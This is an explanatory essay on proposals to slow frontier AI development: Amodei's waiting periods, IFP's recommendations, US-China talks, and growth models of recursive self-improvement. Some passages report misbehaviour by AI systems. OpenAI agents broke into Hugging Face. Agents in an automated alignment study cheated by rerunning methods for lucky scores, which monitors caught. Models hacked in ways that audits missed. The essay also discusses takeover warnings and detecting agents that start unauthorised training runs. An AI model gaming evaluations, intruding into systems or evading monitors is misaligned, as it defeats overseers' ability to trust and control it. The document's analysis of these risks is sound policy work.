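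Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders signed the letter. So did Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind.

The signatories did not ask anyone to stop, pause or even slow down yet. The letter does not specify a speed limit or a condition for imposing one, so people with quite different views could sign it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could easily do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily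 before the government steps in. OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The signatures are therefore good evidence that people close to the work are worried, but weak evidence that they support any particular measure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more precisely, as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given country or worldwide. That would need a schedule of capabilities and dates. Amodei has since proposed a mechanism that needs no dates, because it slows each step from one model to the next.

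### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

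Dario Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too.

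Amodei saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, when prominent researchers called for a six-month pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

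This is a good argument for taking more time now, but it supports a halt about as well as a slowdown, since researchers could keep studying existing models after frontier training stopped. Amodei (2026) opposes a halt for other reasons. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed AI could be built safely.

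thezvi asks whether Amodei would want a pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The worry about authoritarian states would then mostly disappear, and the case against halting would depend on the value of the benefits and on whether AI can be built safely. He finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes it can, or of how Anthropic would notice if it couldn't.

### Five principles and a six-week delay

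The November essay outlines a law with five elements. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed outside body would test the models. Regulators could block a release, internal use or training itself.
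3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with employee-like access would check what companies actually do, much as supervisors work inside banks.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Models that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security could not go ahead.

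The second and fifth principles would let a regulator halt a particular company's training, so the proposal is closer to a conditional halt than Amodei's language suggests. But the fourth would slow every company's loop even if nobody had found a problem.

Amodei recommends a speed limit in the form of a 60-to-90-day wait, during which people would study a new model before it helped to build another. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which also reports that he compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

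Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait of 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it may use the model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

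Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend it if security and alignment have not improved enough. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Amodei calls these voluntary steps experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to repeat them.

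### What a wait does to a model cycle

Suppose a company takes *T* days to develop each new model and must then wait *W* days before starting work on the next. Each generation takes *T* + *W* days instead of *T*, a fractional increase of *W*/*T*.

| Cycle without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days (+12%) | 180 days (+50%) | 210 days (+75%) |
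| 30 days | 44 days (+47%) | 90 days (+200%) | 120 days (+300%) |

Automation can shorten the research but not the wait, so the wait takes up a larger share of each cycle as research gets faster. If automation cut the research from 120 days to 30, a 90-day wait would bring the cycle back to 120 days and cancel the speed-up. With a 14-day wait, new models would still arrive about 2.7 times as often as before automation. Even if research took no time, a company could produce only about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day one.

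A fixed wait is also easier to check than the speed tests in company policies. An inspector needs to know when training ended and when the model began work on its successor, while a speed test requires estimating how much faster research has become and how much of that is due to AI.

These figures assume that all work on the successor stops during the wait, which neither Anthropic's rule nor Amodei's proposal requires. Researchers and older models can keep working on it. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor does, the predecessor can do in 14 days what the new model would have done in 9.3. A 14-day wait would therefore delay the successor by only 4.7 days, or about 4% of a 120-day cycle, and a 90-day wait would delay it by 30 days, or 25%.

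On a 30-day cycle, older models working at that slower rate could finish the successor in 45 days, while the new model was still waiting. The wait would then no longer limit the number of generations, but it would still prevent any model from speeding up research in its first 90 days, which would keep the loop from accelerating without limit. To get the full effect in the table, a law would have to stop all work on the successor during each wait, which would make the wait a short halt.

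### Ways around the wait

The rule only works if it's clear when a new model exists, but companies can improve their models gradually. A company might update a model every week and make it 3% better each time on some measure. After 12 weeks it would be about 43% better, though no single update looked like a significantly more capable model. The company could never use its best model for research if every update restarted the waiting period, and would never have to wait if none did. A better rule would count the total gain since the last version that completed the waiting period, but then regulators would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

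Better tools, or more inference compute per task, can make a model much better at research without changing its weights. The starting date is also open to dispute, because a model in a long reinforcement-learning run may be useful before training officially ends. If the clock started only at the end of training, a company would benefit from using the unfinished model.

The exemption for safety work creates another difficulty. Safety researchers need early access, because studying the new model is the purpose of the wait. But a better method for supervising models may also make them more useful, and a tool written for a safety project can speed up a capabilities team. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge this. The evaluator would need records of every job the new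 model ran and where the results went, and even then some projects would count as both safety and capabilities work.

### Measures that set no speed

Other proposals would prepare for a slowdown without imposing one. IFP examined the claims behind the July letter and found empirical support for the first, that companies are getting close to automating their research. It considers it much harder to establish how serious the risks are and whether pacing would help. It therefore meant its 23 recommendations to be worthwhile even if the danger proves small.

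IFP recommends that Congress require companies to report on how they manage automated research, and that it protect employees who expose problems. IFP also recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. A consortium led by the center and industry would develop ways to verify what AI chips are doing, including a data centre designed so that outsiders could check all its work. Other recommendations cover defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and guidelines that the US would develop with China.

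None of the 23 recommendations limits how fast a company may go. Some, such as building more power supply and data centres, would probably speed up American AI. IFP argues that a larger lead would give the US more time and leverage to deal with the risks. It also worries that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis with cruder measures, and mentions a recent proposal to ban AI data centres. The recommendations make most sense as preparation for a later decision. A testbed that takes years to build may be finished too late if the speed-up is already under way.

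*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants in 2025, and its authors include researchers at Chinese and Western institutions. It recommends that developers thoroughly understand how their models are trained and tested, and that they be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. It also recommends that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, and that they have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing critical software.

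The first two safeguards should be in place by the time AI automates most internal research and engineering. The paper's test is whether a lab would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. Since laying off half the staff would reduce output by roughly half at most, AI that more than doubled a lab's productivity would meet the test. Anthropic's staff estimated a twelvefold productivity uplift, which would meet the test even if the estimate were five times too high, provided the lab as a whole gained as much as individuals did.

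The other two safeguards apply at a higher threshold, where agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year with little computing power and help from only a handful of people. The authors describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". In April 2025 they wrote that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that started then would not be ready before the spring of 2027.

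Although the safeguards contain no speed limit, the first would in effect impose one if regulators enforced it.

### Would it change enough?

Some critics think Amodei's plan would barely affect what companies do. thezvi supports most of it but doubts that the rules would bind a company that wanted to evade them. The major developers already test their models, and a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed very little. He also says that embedded evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. The power to block training addresses part of this objection, but the plan does not specify what evidence of safety would be enough.

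Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the six-week delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it will decide when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic had already told investors in its October 26 stock-market filing that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month. The blog accepts that the company probably did postpone something, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could address much of the objection by confirming the dates and publishing a log of the new model's use during its 14 days, so it counts more against the current experiment than against waiting periods in general.

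It is harder to decide how long the wait should be. Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. He also considers six weeks a substantial delay when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose much of its lead if it alone waited a long time. But METR's outside study of Anthropic took 78 days, from August 12 to October 29. Studying research across the company may take longer than examining one model, but a serious investigation still seems much more likely to fit into 60 to 90 days than into 14.

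### Who would control the speed?

Other critics fear the plan would do too much. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about making AI trustworthy but nothing about doing the same for the officials who could shut it down. According to Freedom Bunker, he also argues that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" let those companies write the rules and keep everyone else out.

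The restriction to frontier companies would spare most start-ups, but a company trying to join the leaders would have to pay for the same testing and evaluators as Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion on the stock market. Whether the waiting period protected incumbents would depend largely on its wording. If it applied only to models that beat the best in the world, a company four months behind could use its new model immediately while the leader waited, and so catch up. If it applied to every company's own best model, followers would wait too and the leaders would keep their advantage.

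Anthropic's lobbying has also raised suspicion about its motives. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state rules on AI risk and let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

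The draft would have made it very hard to stop a dangerous training run. But its requirement to go before a judge is the kind of check on officials that Le Pogam finds missing. An agency that could extend a 90-day wait indefinitely could halt one company while its rivals carried on. Congress could limit that power by capping the extensions and letting the company appeal, while keeping the ordinary wait automatic.

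## The view that automated research is no reason to halt

People who oppose restraining automated AI research argue that AI helping to build AI is ordinary tool use, that halting frontier training would give China the lead, or that a halt would cost too much. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, plays down the danger but says the argument for slowing down should be considered.

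### Ordinary tool use

Marcus was responding to Anthropic's June report on how much of its code Claude writes. In his view, the report showed only faster coding, entirely under human control, whereas AI that can do anything a person can do will require new ideas. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, makes a similar distinction in the Los Angeles Times, saying that researchers who have had models try to train and improve other models have seen minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

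In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam sorts AI self-improvement into five types. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. Types 2 to 4 involve increasing autonomy with diminishing returns, and Type 5 is a runaway loop. Naam thinks developers have made real progress on Types 1 and 2, but doubts that Type 5 will happen without a major conceptual breakthrough.

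Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI's records. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. A research project is a long chain of such tasks. If 20 had to succeed in a row and nobody corrected the failures, the chain would succeed only about 5% of the time (0.86^20). Real agents can notice some of their mistakes and try again, so that estimate is too low, but the calculation shows why a good assistant may still be a poor independent researcher. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added figures from Google, whose models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes.

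Writing more code also doesn't guarantee more discoveries. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that recent gains came largely from training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as coding and maths. Skill at these doesn't necessarily carry over to choosing a research question or abandoning a bad approach, and he cites an experiment in which agents failed at both. He compares a closed loop of AI research to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Because the agents are copies of one model, they tend to converge on the same ideas unless something introduces variety.

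In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, and would rather make society resilient to its failures than restrict its development.

However, slow adoption delays the automation of AI research much less than that of medicine or law, because AI developers can use their own systems. Anthropic let Claude write most of its code without first having to persuade an outside customer or a regulator.

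The best reply from those who favour a halt is that a tool can speed up research dangerously while people are still in charge of the research, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Salvaggio's objection applies here too, because the pace is based on benchmark scores and the models' research judgement may have improved less.

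The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted at length in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI research can be checked in much the way maths can. He is right about a lot of the work, because researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model's score. But it is much harder to check a decision about which problem deserves months of computing power.

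Naam says that he could be wrong and that everyone needs better data. By his own argument, he should change his mind if OpenAI's models become reliable on tasks that take people weeks, or if Anthropic reports research that AI did with no human help. Marcus would presumably need to see a new idea comparable to the ones behind today's models, and Salvaggio would need to see agents that recognise a dead end and start again. OpenAI already publishes figures that could settle Naam's question, but nobody publishes a similar measure for Marcus's or Salvaggio's.

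These doubts are an argument against halting now. They are a much weaker argument against agreeing to halt if AI research becomes fully automated, because that condition will never be met if AI remains an ordinary tool.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

The competition argument depends on AI being far more than an ordinary tool. On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The same day, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and indicated that even America's large defence budget would not protect the country.

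ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the US lead. In August he warned that public opposition to data centres could give China an advantage. The Indian Express reports that Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang oppose Amodei's call for a slowdown. Nvidia would probably lose business in a halt because it sells the chips used for frontier training, but that doesn't make Huang wrong.

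Noah Smith, the economist and Noahpinion author, doubts that governments could stop AI completely even if they were frightened. He quotes a 1993 warning by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge that if some countries ban such machines, "someone else will get them first". Smith thinks a slowdown is possible but hardly worthwhile. Halving the pace might delay an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and he expects safety research to fall behind once the explosion begins. Amodei values an extra year or two of study much more than Smith does.

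The US could lose its lead even if everyone obeyed a halt. A rule against training models more capable than the best existing ones would still let Chinese companies train models that match them. If those companies are about six months behind, as Wildeford and Delaney estimate, they could catch up in roughly that time without breaking the rule. But they could pull ahead, which Bessent says he fears, only by breaking the rule without being caught.

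In objecting to a pause, he also assumes that China would refuse one. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, suggests that Chinese cooperation might therefore change the American position, but concedes that it might not. China's leaders have their own reason to cooperate, because an AI that escaped from a hurried American company could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. President Xi has said that AI should stay "always under human control". The think tank proposed several steps that would not themselves halt training, though a halt would first require some of them. The two countries would set up a hotline, define a "genuine security threat" (a phrase from Chinese state television), form a working group on pacing, publish their safety research and issue a joint presidential statement.

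The US and Chinese governments have begun on the easier parts. Trump and Xi agreed in September to alert each other to serious AI incidents. In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He had said in May that such talks were possible because the US was ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). If that lead gives the US leverage, this is a reason to seek an agreement before the lead shrinks.

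The US government has also accepted some loss of speed. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress. That restricted the models' use, not their training, but it shows that the administration doesn't put speed above every security concern. Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent himself told a House committee that the aim was "the optimal growth rate" and warned against letting the large developers capture their regulators.

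A credible Chinese offer to stop, backed by inspections, would remove Bessent's stated reason for not pausing. Trump might still refuse, because he objects to guardrails that could endanger the US lead, and a shared limit would eventually end that lead. Chinese leaders may distrust the Americans just as much. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, said China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

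Companies face a smaller version of the same problem. Anthropic says it would slow or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same. Marcus calls this "cost-free" rhetoric about an option the company doesn't plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. He is right that a conditional offer requires nothing of the company until someone accepts it, but competitors and governments could accept it and find out whether Anthropic would follow through.

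### Cures and discoveries delayed

A halt would also delay whatever more capable models could do for science and medicine. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have already proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000.

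Existing models would keep working through a halt, so the loss would be only what their successors could have added. Suppose a halt lasts *d* years, better models would have saved *b* lives a year, and the halt lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by *r*. Counting only the *N* people now alive, the halt saves more lives than it costs if

*rN* > *db*.

Suppose better models would save two million people a year. A two-year halt would then lead to four million deaths. With eight billion people alive, the halt would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.05 percentage points. Medical progress also depends on trials and factories, which a better model can't speed up by much. But a small reduction in extinction risk would outweigh even a large medical loss, so evidence of such a reduction should change the mind of someone who objects only on medical grounds.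 A stronger objection is that a halt wouldn't reduce the risk, perhaps because a less careful developer would take the lead.

### Automated safety research

Halting could also slow the work meant to make AI safe. OpenAI values automated research partly because, in its words, an "automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

The best evidence for this hope is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten unwanted behaviours, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a training method before seeing any results, and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Agents could build on each other's findings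 but could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

Three to five tests for each behaviour measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 40% to 91% on an honesty test would close 85% of the gap to a perfect score (51 of 60 points). The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if a method leaves even one test score unimproved. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

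The human ideas came from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflected luck. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

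The agents converged, as Salvaggio would expect. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, yet their scores kept rising. The agents also cheated occasionally. Monitors caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result.

In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training.

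However, all of these behaviours already had tests. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have none, and that failures which appear only over days of work would take much longer to study, so safety could still improve more slowly than capability. The fixes may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, though the test was too small to rule out chance. Audits can miss serious problems too. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release audits had missed the severe misalignment behind its models' hacking incidents.

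The study is a good argument against banning AI from improving AI, but a weaker one against halting frontier training. Its main experiments used an existing model to improve small ones, so the agents could have done the same work during a halt. A halt would prevent developers from using more capable models as safety researchers and from studying failures that appear only in those models.

Repeating the study with successive generations of Claude would show how much that help matters. If newer agents found much better fixes, especially for problems without a ready-made test, a halt would set safety research back considerably. If older agents did about as well, people who oppose a halt because it would slow safety research should reconsider.

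thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November of a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. On that timescale, developers who waited for better automated safety researchers might have to build the dangerous models first.

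## Does automating research lead to runaway progress?

Christiano's warning rests on a forecast that AI will soon improve very rapidly. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. But progress could slow down even after machines take over all of the research, if each improvement is enough harder to find than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes full automation from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of human researchers and chips stops growing.

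### The growth model

Most recent models of this loop build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, the model tracks the level of software, *A*. If *A* doubles, a developer can train an equally capable AI system with half the computing power.

More research effort, *E*, makes *A* grow faster, though perhaps not in proportion, since two teams may try the same idea. Each gain is also harder to find than the last, because people tend to find the easy ideas first. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. Both effects fit into one formula:

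growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^*a* / *A*^*b*

Here *k* is a constant, *a* measures how much extra effort helps, and *b* is the difficulty exponent. If *b* is 1, doubling the level of software halves the growth rate that a given effort produces.

Automation adds the feedback because better software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, so AI labour grows with *A*. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling *A* doubles *E*.

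Whether progress then accelerates depends on the return to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the example of doubling the number of researchers. If software efficiency also doubles, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples, *r* is 2. In the formula, *r* equals *a*/*b* when effort grows steadily.

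At *r* = 1, each doubling of software adds just enough AI labour to offset the greater difficulty of the next doubling, so every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, the added labour outweighs the added difficulty and progress accelerates. Below 1, the added labour is not enough and progress slows, even with no human bottleneck.

With the difficulty exponent set to 1, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*r* − 1), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months.

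| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.23 |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 14 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 35 months | 15 years |
| Eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 4 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. At a constant six months each they would take five years.

*r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how sharply. With *b* at 1, an *r* of 1.2 means doubling the research effort more than doubles the rate of discovery. That is a generous assumption. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) assumes the rate at most doubles. If *a* were 0.6 and *b* 0.5, *r* would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the last.

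Progress can be very fast for a couple of years even if *r* is below 1, which rules out a runaway process. Suppose *r* is 0.7 and automation multiplies research effort by ten overnight. Progress becomes five times faster (10^0.7), so the first doubling takes about five weeks instead of six months. The pace then falls with every doubling and returns to its old level after about eight of them. Those eight doublings take 22 months, compared with four years at the old pace.

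### Why the doublings can't keep getting shorter

In the accelerating case, the doublings take 6 months, then 5.2, then 4.5 and so on. The total never exceeds about 46 months, however many doublings there are, so the model implies that software would become infinitely good in less than four years. Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Some limit that the model leaves out must take effect before then.

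The generation time is how long it takes to design, train and test a better system. If it can never fall below a week, there are at most 52 rounds in a year, each bringing a finite gain, so the total stays finite. Forethought shows that infinite growth in finite time requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. Bigger gains in each round can't substitute for this, though they can still make growth faster than exponential. A compulsory waiting period like Amodei's would raise the minimum generation time.

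Software improvements also have limits. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the speed. Speeding up one component may also do little for the whole system. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system made one important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for this reason. AI could improve one part of the training process very quickly until the parts it can't improve account for nearly all of the cost.

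Runaway progress would therefore be a long but finite burst, and its size would depend on how far away these limits are. Nobody knows whether software has ten doublings left or thirty.

### Can researchers replace chips?

The model so far treats research effort as a single quantity, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and automation provides more labour but not more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

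A simple way to include both is to write research effort as

*E* = *L*^*s* × *X*^(1 − *s*)

where *L* is AI labour, *X* is experiment compute, and *s* is labour's share of the contribution. If *X* stays fixed, doubling software doubles *L* but multiplies *E* by only 2^*s*. Progress then accelerates only if *r* × *s* is above 1. If labour and experiments matter equally, *r* has to exceed 2. One estimate in the same paper puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. If that were also labour's share of research effort, *r* would have to exceed 3.

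Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because it would think ten times faster and never stop. If *s* is a third, 50 times as much labour would make research effort only 3.7 times larger.

The formula also assumes that *s* stays constant, but it may not. Suppose every idea needs a large experiment and the chips can run only 1,000 experiments a month. A million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting, and adding another million would achieve almost nothing. Labour's share would fall towards zero and the loop would stop, even with a high *r*. But researchers can partly replace chips. They can predict results without running the experiment, design smaller tests, or find bugs before they ruin a large one. If AI researchers kept finding ways to do this, labour's share would stay steady or even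 rise.

Better software might also reduce the compute that experiments need. If each doubling of *A* halved the compute needed for a useful experiment, the same chips could run twice as many. *X* would in effect grow along with *L*, and the condition would go back to *r* > 1. This wouldn't happen if experiments had to grow along with the largest models, because the compute saved would go into making each experiment bigger. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way.

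Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from AI companies to try to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If substitution is easy, companies should buy more of whichever becomes relatively cheaper, so their response to price changes might reveal how easy it is. In a paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call the results inconclusive.

A company could get better evidence by running an experiment that randomly gives some teams extra staff and others extra computing power, then compares their progress. That would be expensive, so the paper suggests a cheaper version using AI labour, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' answers would be guesses, but informed by their experience allocating these resources.

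In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chips running agents can't run experiments at the same time, so OpenAI presumably thought the extra labour was worth more at the margin than the experiments it displaced. However, the share may still be small if it started out tiny, and OpenAI didn't report what it gained.

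The supply of chips won't stay fixed in practice either. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. More capable models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make the models better still. This economic loop is slower than the software loop because chips and power stations take time to build, but it could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not.

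### Estimates of the return to research

If software and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the ratio of their growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples each year, because staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the number of chips grew slightly more than threefold. For software, they use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that algorithmic progress in pretraining is also threefold a year. The ratio is therefore 1, which is the dividing line.

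Other researchers' estimates of software progress would raise or lower it substantially. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining methods improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Estimates that also include improvements after pretraining are higher, at 3.5-fold in a 2025 paper by Whitfill and colleagues and tenfold in a 2026 article by Ho for Epoch AI. The middle column below keeps the assumption that effort triples each year.

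| Yearly software progress | Implied *r* | Research gain needed per capability point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× (pretraining, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× (all methods) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× (all methods) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the simple model, better software only adds more copies of the same AI researcher. The last column also accounts for better software making each researcher more capable. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. If each point made research about 15% more productive, those 4.5 points would roughly double research effort. With *r* at 1, that would be enough to double software again in the same time, and the loop would sustain itself.

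Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The paper concludes that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

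That conclusion is fragile. With Ho's tenfold estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to 7%, and 9% would already be above it. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold figure is probably too high, and engineers' productivity rises more than research as a whole because labour is only one input. In a METR note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any of the bottlenecks is strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

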